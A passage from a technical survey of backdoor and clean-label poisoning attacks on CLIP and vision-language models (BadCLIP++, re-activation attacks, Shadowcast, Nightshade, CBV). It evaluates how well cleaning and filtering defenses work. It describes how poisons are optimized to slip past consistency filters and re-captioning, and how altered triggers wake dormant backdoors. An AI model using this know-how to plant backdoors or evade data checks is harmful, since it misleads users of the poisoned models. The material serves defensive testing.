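In the example, $\kappa$ would have to be below 5. If $\kappa$ were 100, the gap would have to be less than 1% of the distance between bananas and other photos. Liang and colleagues give no estimate of $\kappa$ for CLIP.

The last step bounds what one clean step of size $\alpha$ does to the backdoor's loss. With $g_b$ for the backdoor gradient, $g_c$ for the clean gradient, $\theta$ now for the angle between them and $H$ for a limit on the curvature of the backdoor's loss,

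$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\ \le\ -\alpha\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}H\alpha^2\|g_c\|^2$$

If $\cos\theta$ is positive and the step is small enough, the right side is negative, and cleaning actually strengthens the backdoor a little.

### How far the argument reaches

The algebra is sound, but the result applies only to one small step. The cleaning in these experiments took about 15,600 steps (ten passes over 100,000 pairs in batches of 64), and the conditions would have to hold at each of them.

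Liang and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients, using only cases where the stamped photos already satisfied the clustering conditions:

| Model | Mean cosine | Batches with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 0.035 | 75% |
| BadCLIP++ after clean fine-tuning | 0.045 | 92% |
| BadCLIP | −0.001 | 42% |
| BadCLIP after clean fine-tuning | −0.008 | 39% |

The difference between the attacks is in the predicted direction, but a cosine of 0.035 corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees, so the gradients are nearly perpendicular. If the stamped cluster sat on top of the bananas and the simplified pulls described the training well, the cosine would be near 1. This is probably because few clean batches contain a banana, so most of the clean gradient comes from dogs, cars and beaches and is unrelated to the backdoor.

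That suggests a simpler explanation for why backdoors persist, which is that clean fine-tuning has little effect on them. BadCLIP fits this explanation, since its gradients are slightly opposed on average, yet it kept an ASR of 89.60% after CleanCLIP. The comparison lacks a control using an ordinary visible patch, which CleanCLIP does remove. If the patch's gradients are also close to perpendicular, the cosine does not explain which backdoors survive.

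The measurements also allow a rough check on how small the step has to be. The bound guarantees no increase only if

$$\alpha\ \le\ \frac{2\cos\theta\,\|g_b\|}{H\,\|g_c\|}$$

Liang and colleagues put the largest curvature of the backdoor's loss at about 160,000. With the mean cosine of 0.035 and gradients of equal size, the limit on the step size is about $4.4\times10^{-7}$. Their cleaning runs used a learning rate of $4.5\times10^{-6}$, about ten times that limit. The comparison is loose because those runs used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for every weight, while the theorem assumes a plain gradient step. In the quarter of batches where the cosine is negative, no step size satisfies the bound.

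The theorem's hardest assumption to accept is that the weights remain, after the clean step, in a region where the alignment loss is small. That loss is small when stamped images still match their planted captions, which means the backdoor is still largely in place. If cleaning removed the backdoor, the model would be outside this region by definition, so the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. Liang and colleagues write that the alignment and anchor losses keep the model in the region in practice. But those losses act during the attacker's training, and a defender who downloads the model has no reason to keep them. The defender can use a higher learning rate, train for longer, or add a loss that drives the model out of the region.

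The proof also assumes that clean training uses only the contrastive loss, without CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss or CleanerCLIP's false captions. It bounds the backdoor's loss, but tests measure the ASR. The two usually move together, but stamped photos can stop being classified as bananas while the average loss stays flat. The abstract describes a non-increasing upper bound on the ASR, which would favor the defender, but the derivation gives an upper bound on the loss.

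The measured 99.98% still stands, but it is evidence only about CleanCLIP at the setting used. The theorem gives no reason to expect the same result from a more aggressive method.

### Defenses that BadCLIP++ has yet to face

The BadCLIP++ experiments test nineteen defenses, including four that clean by fine-tuning, all in the table above. They omit PAR, InverTune, CBPT, which tunes the text prompts for each class, and RVPT, which tunes small learned additions on the image side. PAR had been public since 2024 and InverTune since June 2025, both before BadCLIP++ appeared.

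PAR is the most informative of these to try because it breaks the persistence argument's main assumption. It changes the encoders until clean images have vectors unrelated to their old ones, and a bound for small steps near the poisoned weights does not cover such a change. If BadCLIP++ survived PAR at $\rho=2.15$, the published proof could not explain it. The test should include the data-only version and run PAR at several thresholds, since the striped patch needed a higher one.

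InverTune would test an attack's trigger more than its training. If stamped images really lie at the center of the banana cluster, neuron activity may differ less between a stamped dog photo and a real banana photo, and a repair aimed at those neurons could damage the model's recognition of bananas. Testers should therefore report accuracy on the target class separately, because a loss in one class out of a thousand barely changes overall accuracy.

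CBPT and RVPT tune prompts without changing the model's weights. The persistence argument covers only changes to the weights, so it doesn't apply to either method, and only an experiment can show whether they stop BadCLIP++.

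## Checking whether a backdoor was removed or only hidden

When cleaning lowers the ASR to a few percent, the model may have lost the connection between the patch and bananas, or may still have one too weak to change the answer. The ASR can be the same in both cases because it counts only the images on which the banana caption ranks first.

In an invented example, the dog photo without the patch has a similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.10 with "a photo of a banana". In the poisoned model, adding the patch changes these to 0.18 and 0.30, so the model answers "banana". After cleaning, the patched photo's similarities are 0.22 and 0.21. The model now answers "dog", which counts as a success for the defense when measured by ASR, but the patch still roughly doubles the banana similarity, and a slightly different patch might make the model answer "banana" again.

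A tester can measure this by recording the gap between the target caption $c^*$ and its best rival for each stamped image:

$$m(x)=\cos\big(f(x\oplus b),g(c^*)\big)-\max_{c\neq c^*}\cos\big(f(x\oplus b),g(c)\big)$$

The ASR is the share of images with $m(x)>0$. In the example, the stamped photo's gap is +0.12 before cleaning and −0.01 after. The same photo without the patch has a gap of −0.18, so the stamped photo should return to about that value if cleaning removed the link. The gap would also help identify cases like those left by CleanerCLIP, where "banana" was no longer the top class for some of BadCLIP's stamped images but was still among the most likely.

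This check still uses one trigger, one model and one way of using the model. A backdoor that looks absent can turn up when any of them changes.

### Changing the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, argue that many defenses leave a backdoor dormant. Their first piece of evidence comes from inside the network. They took a clean image classifier, a poisoned one, and the poisoned one after a defense, and picked out the neurons whose activity the trigger changes most in the poisoned model. They then ran stamped images through all three models and measured, layer by layer, how closely the activity of those neurons matched the poisoned model's. With $S_D$ for the defended model's similarity to the poisoned model, $S_C$ for the clean model's, and $L$ for the number of layers, their *backdoor existence coefficient*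 is

$$\text{BEC}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{S_D^{(l)}-S_C^{(l)}}{1-S_C^{(l)}}$$

A value of 0 means that these neurons respond as they do in a clean model, and 1 means that they respond as they did just after the poisoning. If the defended model's similarity were 0.8 in every layer and the clean model's were 0.4, the coefficient would be (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

The coefficient stayed high for many defended classifiers whose ASR was close to zero. It was especially high for FST, a defense that resets the last layers. This makes sense because doing so can disconnect the backdoor from the output while earlier layers still respond to the trigger. Defenses that resemble adversarial training, where the model trains on inputs altered to fool it, had lower coefficients.

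The coefficient compares neurons by their position in the network, which is a weakness when the clean model was trained separately. Fine-tuning leaves most neurons doing roughly the same job in the same place, but a separately trained model's neurons in those positions may do something else entirely. Part of a high value may then reflect only that the defended model descends from the poisoned one. Computing the same quantity for neurons that do not respond to the trigger would indicate how large that part is. CLIP suits the measure better than the image classifiers on which Zhu, Liang and Wu demonstrate it. When an attacker poisons OpenAI's released model by fine-tuning, the released model is a common ancestor of the poisoned and cleaned models, so the neurons correspond in all three.

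Their second piece of evidence is behavioral. They kept the original trigger and looked for one small change to it, the same for every image, that would make the defended model give the attacker's answer again. No pixel could change by more than 5% of its full range. They considered one attacker who can read the defended model's weights and another who has no access to it. The second attacker cleans copies of the poisoned model, finds a change that works on those, and tries it on the defended model. This is realistic because anyone who publishes a poisoned CLIP model can also run CleanCLIP on it.

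For CLIP, they poisoned OpenAI's model in the same way as the BadCLIP experiments. These are the ASRs after CleanCLIP:

| Attack | Undefended | Cleaned, original trigger | Cleaned, altered trigger, attacker has the weights | Cleaned, altered trigger, attacker uses own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 96.65% | 17.29% | 57.76% | 47.30% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 97.71% | 18.57% | 89.61% | 72.65% |
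| Sine-wave pattern (SIG) | 77.71% | 21.68% | 87.04% | 82.55% |
| TrojVQA | 98.21% | 49.82% | 87.43% | 78.25% |
| Average | 92.57% | 26.84% | 80.46% | 70.19% |

After plain fine-tuning, the average attack success rate rose from 56.84% with the original trigger to about 92% with an altered one, whether or not the attacker had the model's weights. Zhu, Liang and Wu suspect that the altered trigger transfers so well because plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP are similar methods. PAR and InverTune remove backdoors in quite different ways, so a trigger developed against CleanCLIP might work less well against those defenses.

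### Did the search wake the backdoor or find a new weakness?

In one unusual row of the table, the sine-wave pattern reached 87.04% on the cleaned model, up from 77.71% before cleaning. Reactivating the old backdoor could hardly make it stronger than it was originally, so the altered trigger must produce some of the effect on its own.

It very likely is, because a single small change, like the one InverTune searches for, can make even an unpoisoned network misread many images. To see how much this contributes, Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same search on clean image classifiers:

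| Classifier and data | ASR on clean models | ASR on defended models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photos) | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB (traffic signs) | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% |

The first row changes the interpretation of the headline result, in which the search raised the average ASR on CIFAR-10 over seven attacks and six defenses from 17% to 94%. The same search reached 85% on models that never had a backdoor, so a history of poisoning accounts for about nine points rather than the full 77-point increase. On Tiny ImageNet, the difference between previously poisoned models and models that never had a backdoor is 31 points, which is much better evidence that something remained. Across most attacks, the defended models with a higher coefficient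 were also easier to reactivate, which a general weakness alone would not predict.

Zhu, Liang and Wu give no such control for CLIP, so we can't tell how much of the 80.46% average comes from leftover backdoor and how much from ordinary fragility. The test of OpenAI's CLIP uses 1,000 classes, which may make it harder to push every image toward one of them, but that is a guess.

A tester can supply the control in two ways. One is to put a poison-free copy of the model through the same cleaning, since cleaning can itself make a model more or less fragile, and then run the same search on it. The other is to rerun the search on the cleaned model toward classes that nobody planted, such as "teapot" or "bus". If the search reaches "teapot" as easily as the planted "banana", it has not found the backdoor. Some classes are easier targets than others, so the tester needs to try several.

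The search should also be run with different limits on the size of the allowed change. With a generous enough limit, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every defended classifier, so that result can't show whether a backdoor remains. If one does remain, the search should succeed at small limits where it still fails against the poison-free copy.

The altered trigger can still harm users, since a model that misreads four in five images is a problem whatever the cause. But the cause matters for judging the defense, because a cleaning method can't be expected to fix a weakness the model had before the attack. As one remedy, Zhu, Liang and Wu tried adding random noise to every image entering an image classifier. Noise as large as the change to the trigger cut clean accuracy to between 67% and 70% and still left the ASR between 57% and 75%, so it is a poor substitute for removing the backdoor.

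### Changing the model

A cleaning method can also look more effective than it is because of the model it was tested on. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP-style models on poisoned datasets of 3 million and 6 million image-caption pairs, using several training objectives, and then cleaned each model with CleanCLIP. Models trained with stronger objectives had higher zero-shot accuracy, but CleanCLIP was ineffective against their backdoors even after extensive tuning of its settings.

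The tuning makes badly chosen settings an unlikely explanation for the failure, but they remain a possible explanation in the BadCLIP experiments.

The training objective may matter because CleanCLIP uses a kind of self-supervised loss that is also commonly added to strengthen CLIP's pre-training. A backdoor learned while that loss was active has already survived it throughout pre-training, so a few more passes are unlikely to remove it. CleanCLIP would then work best on models trained with the contrastive loss alone, like the from-scratch models of Bansal and colleagues, because its self-supervised loss is new to them. If this explanation is right, a cleaning loss should work better when it differs from everything used in the model's pre-training, which is easy to test.

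Higher accuracy alone is a less convincing explanation, because CleanCLIP also worked on OpenAI's far more accurate model in the 2023 experiments. But that backdoor was added after the model had been trained, while Verma and colleagues studied backdoors planted during pre-training. The two results are compatible if the training objective and the time of planting both matter.

Although the first version of the Verma and colleagues paper appeared in November 2023, the BadCLIP, CleanerCLIP and BadCLIP++ cleaning experiments all start from OpenAI's released model, with a backdoor planted after its original training. Good results in those papers are therefore weak evidence for a developer who trains a model on scraped data with a stronger objective. A test for that developer should include at least one model poisoned from the start of training, preferably with the objective the developer plans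 to use.

When a defense is tested across a range of settings, two ASRs are worth reporting. The first is the lowest ASR among settings that keep clean accuracy acceptable, which is the best the defense could do. The second is the ASR at the setting a real defender would pick. Defenders don't know the trigger, so they can't measure ASR and can only choose by clean accuracy or a rule fixed in advance. If the first ASR is 5% and the second is 60%, the defense works only for someone who already knows the attack.

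A tester can also vary the cleaning data. Every fine-tuning method described so far assumes that the trusted pairs are clean, but developers often take such pairs from the same web sources as the training data. CleanCLIP's contrastive loss doesn't distinguish a stamped photo with a banana caption from a correctly captioned one, so even a few such pairs would partly counteract the cleaning on every pass over the data. A tester can find out how many it takes to cancel the cleaning by adding poisoned pairs to the trusted set a few at a time.

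### Changing the use

Most people use CLIP for more than zero-shot classification. Some train their own classifier on the image vectors, and others use CLIP to search a photo collection with a text query (retrieval), reorder a short list of results (reranking), or choose the best of several generated pictures (selection). The BadCLIP experiments showed that a backdoor can behave differently in a linear probe. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) examine this more widely in *Beyond Native Success*, using an audit they call DIFE.

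They reproduced five attacks on the same CLIP model, a vision transformer initialized with OpenAI's weights, then froze each poisoned model and ran it through these uses. The main tests use CIFAR-10. For each combination of model and use, they first check whether the trigger can enter the system and whether the attacker's goal makes sense there. For instance, a patch can't enter a system that reads only text. They mark such cases as not applicable rather than counting them as a success rate of zero.

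| Poisoned model | Zero-shot classification | Classifier trained on image vectors | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder (trains the image encoder to give stamped images the target's vector) | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| Carlini and Terzis's 2021 attack | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| The unrelated BadCLIP attack on prompt learning | 9.73% | 100% | 0.10% |
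| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71% | Not applicable | 0.09% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a clean model also puts about 10% of stamped photos in the target class. The two values just under 10% therefore mean the trigger had no effect.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that success in the attack's original test does not certify the risk of a model as a whole. The fourth row of the table supports this most clearly. A tester who ran only the ordinary zero-shot test would have passed this model, although the attack succeeds every time against a classifier that uses only image vectors. The attack uses a learned prompt, a set of trained vectors that replaces the wording of the class captions, and its target behavior appeared only when both the trigger and the prompt were present. With either alone, the rate stayed at 10%, which is hard to reconcile with 100% success on image vectors alone. The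 classifier test probably kept the attacker's prompt in place, since Xiang and colleagues list downstream classification with the prompt and trigger as this attack's original protocol.

The retrieval column is harder to believe. Zero-shot classification and retrieval use the same similarity between an image and a caption. If a stamped dog photo is closer to "airplane" than to any other class, a search for airplanes in a collection containing the photo should rank it high. BadCLIP++ reports a similar effect in the other direction, where most of BadCLIP's stamped images still retrieved a target caption first after cleaning. Three different attacks also score exactly 0.01%, which looks more like the lowest value the metric can report than a measurement of three backdoors.

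The audit's larger retrieval and reranking tests, on captioned MSCOCO photos, have a clearer problem because their trigger is a nonsense word placed before the search query. A word can't set off a backdoor that responds to a patch, so BadEncoder, BadCLIP and the 2021 attack all score zero, as any clean model would. By the audit's own rule, these cases seem to be not applicable. Testing for the danger would mean adding photos stamped with the patch to the collection, as an attacker might by uploading them to a photo site, and counting how often an ordinary search for the target returns them.

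The audit is on firmer ground where it tests backdoors in the text encoder. ToxicTextCLIP poisons through captions, but its reproduced version was weak even in its own test, where the target entered the top five results 7.5% of the time, or 21.5% with the best settings. Its failure in other uses says little. Xiang and colleagues therefore built an attack of their own, BadTextTower, whose attacker changes the text encoder and leaves the image encoder alone. With the trigger word in front, a caption about cars behaves like a caption about airplanes. The results were strong:

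- In prompt-based classification, 99.1% of airplane photos matched the triggered car caption.
- In MSCOCO search, the trigger raised the share of queries with an airplane picture in first place by 52.5 percentage points.
- When the model chose among pictures from a clean image generator, it picked the target 100% of the time, compared with 24.8% for a clean CLIP model.
- A classifier trained on the image vectors showed almost nothing, at 0.17%.

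Nearly all the cleaning experiments described so far test for a backdoor by stamping a pattern on images and checking the predicted class. This test would miss BadTextTower. Cleaning methods that work on both encoders, such as CleanCLIP, may still remove it, but testing with image triggers can't show whether they do.

Xiang and colleagues did not clean their models first, so their audit does not show what cleaning leaves behind in each use. However, their method for locating a backdoor can be used to find out. They combine the image encoder of the poisoned model with the text encoder of a clean one, and vice versa. For BadCLIP, the attack success rate was 99.93% with the poisoned image encoder and clean text encoder, and 9.94% with the clean image encoder and poisoned text encoder, so the whole backdoor was in the image encoder.

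The same swap can test a cleaned model. If CleanerCLIP works only by moving the vectors of the banana captions, the cleaned image encoder still maps stamped dogs to where those captions used to be. Pairing it with OpenAI's original text encoder would then make the model label stamped dogs as bananas again. A tester should also check the mixed model's clean accuracy, because the swap is uninformative if the two encoders no longer match. This happens after a method like PAR, which makes the new vectors almost unrelated to the old ones.

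### Which test decides

| Result | What it can mean | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|
| The ASR is low, but the target still scores high on stamped images | Cleaning weakened the link without removing it | Compare the score gap with that of a poison-free model on the same stamped images |
| A small change to the trigger restores the ASR | A dormant backdoor, or a weakness that clean models share | Run the same search on a poison-free copy after the same cleaning, and toward classes nobody planted |
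| Cleaning works on one model | The method is good, or the backdoor was easy to remove from that model | Repeat on a model poisoned from the start of training with a stronger objective, sweeping the settings |
| The ASR is low in zero-shot classification but high in a classifier on image vectors | The image encoder still responds to the trigger | Pair the cleaned image encoder with a clean text encoder |
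| The ASR is zero in some use | The backdoor does not work there, or the trigger never got in | Run the poisoned model before cleaning through the same test, with the trigger in the input that the use reads |

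## Testing with clean-label pairs, whose captions are true

An attacker who uses clean-label pairs leaves the caption honest and does the damage through the picture.

An attacker who wants a model to describe dogs as bananas can start with a real photo of a banana, captioned "a banana on a plate", and change its pixels slightly. People still see a banana, but the image encoder now gives the photo nearly the same vector as photos of dogs. Training on the pair teaches the model to associate such vectors with banana captions. The model then describes real dogs as bananas, although no pair in the training data shows a dog with a banana caption.

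### The objective

Call $D$ the concept that the picture shows and the caption names (banana), and $O$ the concept that the attacker wants misread (dog). Let $x_D$ and $x_O$ be photos of each, and $f$ the surrogate's image encoder. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, look for the poisoned image $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p}\ \|f(x_p)-f(x_O)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x_p-x_D\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

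The first part moves the poison's features closer to the dog photo's, and the constraint limits how much any pixel can differ from the banana photo. The idea comes from earlier attacks on image classifiers. The caption has to name $D$ clearly, because the model will learn to give $D$ as an answer.

The attack works only if the victim's encoder makes the same mistake as the surrogate's and keeps making it during training. Fine-tuning a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images in text) suits the attacker because developers typically freeze the image encoder and train the other parts. When CLIP trains from scratch, its encoder keeps changing, so the altered banana image may not stay close to the dog images in the embedding space. Training might teach the encoder to recognize the banana again. Shadowcast and the two similar attacks described below target other kinds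 of training, so they don't show whether this would happen.

### A low score from one encoder, a normal score from another

The altered banana photo has nearly the vector of a dog photo, so the surrogate should also give it about the same consistency score as a dog photo with a banana caption. With $g(c)$ for the caption's vector and all vectors scaled to length 1, the two scores can differ only a little:

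$$\big|\cos(f(x_p),g(c))-\cos(f(x_O),g(c))\big|\ \le\ \|f(x_p)-f(x_O)\|$$

Suppose again that an honest pair scores 0.3, a dog photo with a banana caption scores 0.1, and the filter's cutoff is 0.2. If the attacker brings the altered photo to within 0.05 of the dog photo's vector in this one encoder, its score there is at most 0.15, and the filter drops the clean-label pair as it would a dirty-label pair.

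An unrelated encoder should place the photo among the bananas and score the pair near 0.3, because the pixels have barely changed and the attacker did not optimize them against that encoder. In practice, some of the disguise carries over, since small changes that fool one network often affect others. Even so, filtering with an unrelated public CLIP model may let the poisons through, while filtering with the victim's own encoder could catch many of them. Using the victim's encoder is easy to try for LLaVA-1.5, the vision-language model that Shadowcast attacks, because its image encoder comes from a CLIP model with a matching text encoder.

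An adaptive attacker could probably get past that check as well. Turning the photo's vector about six degrees toward the banana caption would raise its score from 0.1 to 0.21, and the photo would still be closer to the dog photo than most dog photos are to each other. None of the attack papers below tests whether small pixel changes can move the vector that precisely, so a tester would have to add the score to the attack's objective and run the attack.

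A tester should run each finished poison through several checks:

| Check | What the result means |
|---|---|
| Consistency score from the surrogate | A low score means the disguise works. A normal score means it failed, or that the attacker adapted the poison to the filter |
| Consistency score from the encoder the victim starts with | A low score means the poison should work on this victim, and that the developer could catch it with this encoder. A normal score means the pair gets through but may have no effect |
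| Consistency score from an encoder with a different design and training | How the poison fares against a developer who filters with some public model |
| New caption from a captioning model | A caption that names $D$ leaves the poison as it was, and one that names $O$ disarms it |
| Captions of the most similar images | They disagree with the poison's caption if the encoder places the image among photos of $O$ |
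| All of these after resizing, cropping and compression | Whether the disguise survives ordinary processing |
| A person comparing picture and caption | Whether the pair really is clean-label |

Re-captioning helps against dirty-label pairs because the captioning model replaces a false caption with a true one. In a clean-label pair the caption is already true, so a captioning model that recognizes the banana just writes another banana caption. Re-captioning helps here only when the captioning model makes the same mistake as the victim and writes "a dog", because the pair then teaches the victim nothing false. OTCCLIP chooses new captions with the victim's own encoders, so it might do better against these poisons than an outside captioning model, at least once those encoders have learned enough to make the mistake.

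### Shadowcast: false answers to ordinary questions

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 images with detailed descriptions and planted between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs. Two of their four tasks aimed to make the model give a wrong name, calling Donald Trump Joe Biden or a check-engine light a low-fuel light. The other two aimed to make it argue for something false, that junk food is healthy or that playing video games is good for children's physical health. The user shows an ordinary photo and asks an ordinary question, with no trigger in either. They tested each task on 200 new photos.

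With 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the data, the model gave the wrong name more than 60% of the time. With 50 pairs the rate passed 95% for Trump and 80% for the warning light. The model's scores on two standard question-answering benchmarks hardly changed.

In the video-game task, the model trained on clean data already described gaming as good for physical health for about half of the test images, so only the rise above that half can be attributed to the attack. For both persuasion tasks, a language model judged whether each answer was a success, and it agreed with human raters 99% of the time. The raters also scored how coherent and relevant the answers were, but they did not judge whether the altered pictures look altered. The only support for the claim that people cannot spot the poisons is therefore the limit on pixel changes and the published examples.

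Several things weakened the attack:

- **Other encoders.** Xu and colleagues crafted poisons on two other vision-language models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and used them against LLaVA-1.5. The success rates fell but generally stayed high, and they rose with the number of poisons in every case except the junk-food task with MiniGPT-v2.
- **Random cropping and resizing during training.** The attack still worked on all four tasks. It worked better when the attacker applied the same changes while crafting the poisons.
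- **JPEG compression.** The attack kept its effect on three of the four tasks. Poisons crafted to withstand compression did better in most cases.

The last two results are more useful than a test with fixed poisons because they include an attack adapted to the countermeasure. But cropping and compression are ordinary steps in preparing data, and Xu and colleagues list the lack of any test against a real defense as a limitation.

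The figure of 50 pairs also comes from a small dataset, where 50 pairs are 1.4% of the total. The experiments vary the number of poisons but keep the clean data fixed, so they cannot show whether 50 would be enough in a fine-tuning set a hundred times larger.

### Nightshade: the same pairs in an image generator

A text-to-image model works in the opposite direction, from a caption to a picture, and so the same kind of pair has the opposite effect. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, take a photo of a dog with a true caption about a dog and alter it until the generator's image encoder gives it the features of a cat. The model learns that the word "dog" goes with those features, and a user who asks for a dog gets a cat. In the notation used for Shadowcast, the objective is

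$$\min_{x_p}\ \|f(x_p)-f(x_O)\|_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(d(x_p,x_D)-p,\ 0\big)$$

where $d$ estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The penalty is zero until the difference exceeds $p$, and then it grows.

Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. They trained one generator from scratch on a million pairs and updated three pretrained ones (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) on 100,000 new pairs each. They used an image classifier and 185 human raters to check whether the poisoned models still drew what the prompt described. By the classifier's count, clean models failed less than 8% of the time.

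| Attack | Model | Poisons per concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dirty-label pairs | Trained from scratch | 500 | 77% by classifier, 82% by people |
| Plain dirty-label pairs | Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 92% by classifier, 98% by people |
| Plain dirty-label pairs | Updated | 750 | 85% |
| Nightshade | All four | 50 | 70% to 80% |
| Nightshade | All four | 200 | Over 84% |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of true captions on the poison's strength, because it changes several things at once. Shan and colleagues also chose captions that focus on the target word and made the poison images imitate typical, generated pictures of cats, so that all the poisons push the model in the same direction. Clean pairs about dogs are much more varied and partly cancel each other out. When Shan and colleagues instead built poisons with Glaze, an earlier tool that alters images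 in a similar way, they needed 800, about as many as with plain dirty-label pairs. So the consistency of the poisons probably accounts for most of the added strength, while the true captions help them get past filters and people.

The result with a hundred or so poisons applies to small training runs and to updates of a finished model. Poisons compete only with clean pairs about the same concept, and the attack on the model trained from scratch needed about 2% as many poisons as clean pairs. That was a small number because the average concept had only 2,260 clean pairs. The finished generators had learned each concept from an average of 986,000. If the 2% held at that scale, poisoning one of these generators from the start of training would take about 20,000 images per concept.

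With 200 poison images, the attack succeeded 72% to 90% of the time when the poisons were crafted on one generator and used on another, compared with 87% to 96% when the two models matched. Further training on clean data weakened the attack only slowly. A model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean pairs.

#### The filters

Shan and colleagues planted 300 poison samples per concept and tested several defenses, including three filters set to discard about 10% of clean data.

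| Defense | Share of Nightshade poisons caught | Drop in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discard pairs with the highest training loss | 47% | Under 5% |
| Discard pairs with the lowest consistency score | 47% (89% for dirty-label pairs) | Under 4% |
| Discard pairs with unusual gradients | Under 32% | Not reported |
| Replace all captions with ones from the captioning model BLIP | Does not apply | Under 6% |

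BLIP mostly wrote captions that named the poisoned concept or something close to it, as one would expect from a model that recognizes the dog. Shan and colleagues say that the defense needs a captioning model that extracts the correct text from a poisoned image, but "dog" is already the correct text, and the caption that would make the pair harmless is "cat".

The consistency filter caught far more than the 10% a random filter would have caught, so its encoder detects part of the disguise. Shan and colleagues suggest that it misses most of the disguise because it learns a different task from the generator's encoder. The generator's encoder has to reconstruct images, so it keeps fine detail, while the filter's encoder matches images to text and keeps broad content. The researchers leave testing a filter whose encoder resembles the generator's to future work.

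The number of poisons also makes the filters look weaker than they are. If a filter catches 47% of 300 poisons, 159 remain, which is more than Nightshade needs. With 100 poisons, 53 would remain. The success rate with 50 poisons was 70% to 80%, so the filter's effect would have been easier to see. An attacker can compensate by planting more poisons, but a tester measuring the filter should start near the smallest number that works.

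Shan and colleagues gave the defender access to the crafting method and the surrogate, but did not adapt the attack to any filter. The poisons passed the filter because its encoder happened to differ from the generator's.

#### A tool for artists

Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade to protect artists and other image owners, whose requests not to be scraped are easy to ignore. Publishing altered pictures makes it costly to train on them without permission. The researchers released Nightshade as a standalone app and counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days, but that count doesn't measure how many altered pictures ended up online or in a training set.

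Some clean-label poisons in web data probably come from people protecting their own work. A filter that removes their pictures from the training set does what those people want. A defense that scrubs the alteration so the developer can train on the picture anyway goes against their wishes, and a tester who evaluates such a defense should say so.

### A patch on honest banana photos

Bansal and colleagues' CleanCLIP experiments included a clean-label attack on CLIP itself, which they call label-consistent. It puts an undisguised patch on images whose captions already mention bananas. Before any cleaning, its attack success rate was 83.58%, compared with 99.94% for the same kind of patch with false captions.

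In a false pair, only the patch predicts the banana caption, so the model has to learn that link. The figure is lower for clean-label pairs because the banana predicts the caption too, which makes the patch just one more clue. At test time, the patch also has to compete with whatever the photo really shows.

The label-consistent attack almost entirely evaded a consistency filter. Bansal and colleagues scored all pairs with OpenAI's clean CLIP model and flagged those with the lowest scores. This caught 65% of the visible-patch poisons with false captions and 54% of the overlay poisons, but only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent ones. Training meant to unlearn the flagged pairs left the attack success rate at 88.20%. A person looking through the images would have caught more, because the patch is visible.

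Other defenses worked well:

| Defense | Label-consistent patch | Patch with false captions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised loss added from the start of training | 0.01% | 90.72% |
| CleanCLIP with 10,000 clean pairs | 27.52% | 53.00% |
| CleanCLIP with 50,000 clean pairs | 20.28% | 50.32% |
| CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs | 11.08% | 10.46% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where adding CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss to pre-training removed this attack completely, though it hardly helped against the patch with false captions or the two other dirty-label attacks. The loss probably taught the encoder to recognize the banana well and ignore the patch, which is random noise, and nothing in the pairs forced the model to learn the patch. If that is right, a structured trigger such as stripes might survive, since *Perturb and Recover* found that CleanCLIP's self-supervised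 loss handles noise triggers much better than structured ones. Bansal and colleagues did not test this or adapt the attack to any defense.

Anyone testing a defense for CLIP pre-training should therefore treat this attack as a minimum test. It gets past consistency filters without any effort from the attacker, but when clean data are scarce, it is easier to remove than a dirty-label patch.

### CBV: hiding the trigger in the picture

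Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, combine a trigger with altered features, so that the poisoned pictures show no patch. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, which they optimize once to upset the match between any picture and its caption, much like the single perturbation that InverTune searches for. They then take an ordinary training photo, keep its caption word for word, and have a diffusion model (the kind behind most image generators) redraw its most important region. The redrawing favors results whose features resemble those of a photo that carries the trigger:

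$$\max_{x_p}\ \cos\big(f(x_p),f(x_{\text{trig}})\big)\quad\text{while } x_p \text{ stays visually close to the original}$$

Here $x_{\text{trig}}$ has the same role as the dog photo in Shadowcast, and the surrogate is a CLIP model. A term for the text paired with the triggered photo also helps. Without it, the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 85.77% to 74.47%.

In the main experiments, Guo and colleagues tried to make models describe a dog when shown a triggered photo of a person. They poisoned 5% of the training data and attacked four vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen-2.5-VL and InstructBLIP) on captioning and question answering.

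| Attack | ASR, captioning | ASR, question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Four dirty-label attacks on vision-language models | 88% to 95% | 88% to 94% |
| Shadowcast | 56% to 58% | 63% to 66% |
| Five earlier clean-label attacks | 7% to 15% | 5% to 14% |
| CBV | 84% to 88% | 84% to 86% |

Guo and colleagues list Shadowcast as dirty-label because its attacker writes new captions, although those captions are true. Shadowcast was also built to work without a trigger, so its middling result here is weak evidence of how well it works as designed.

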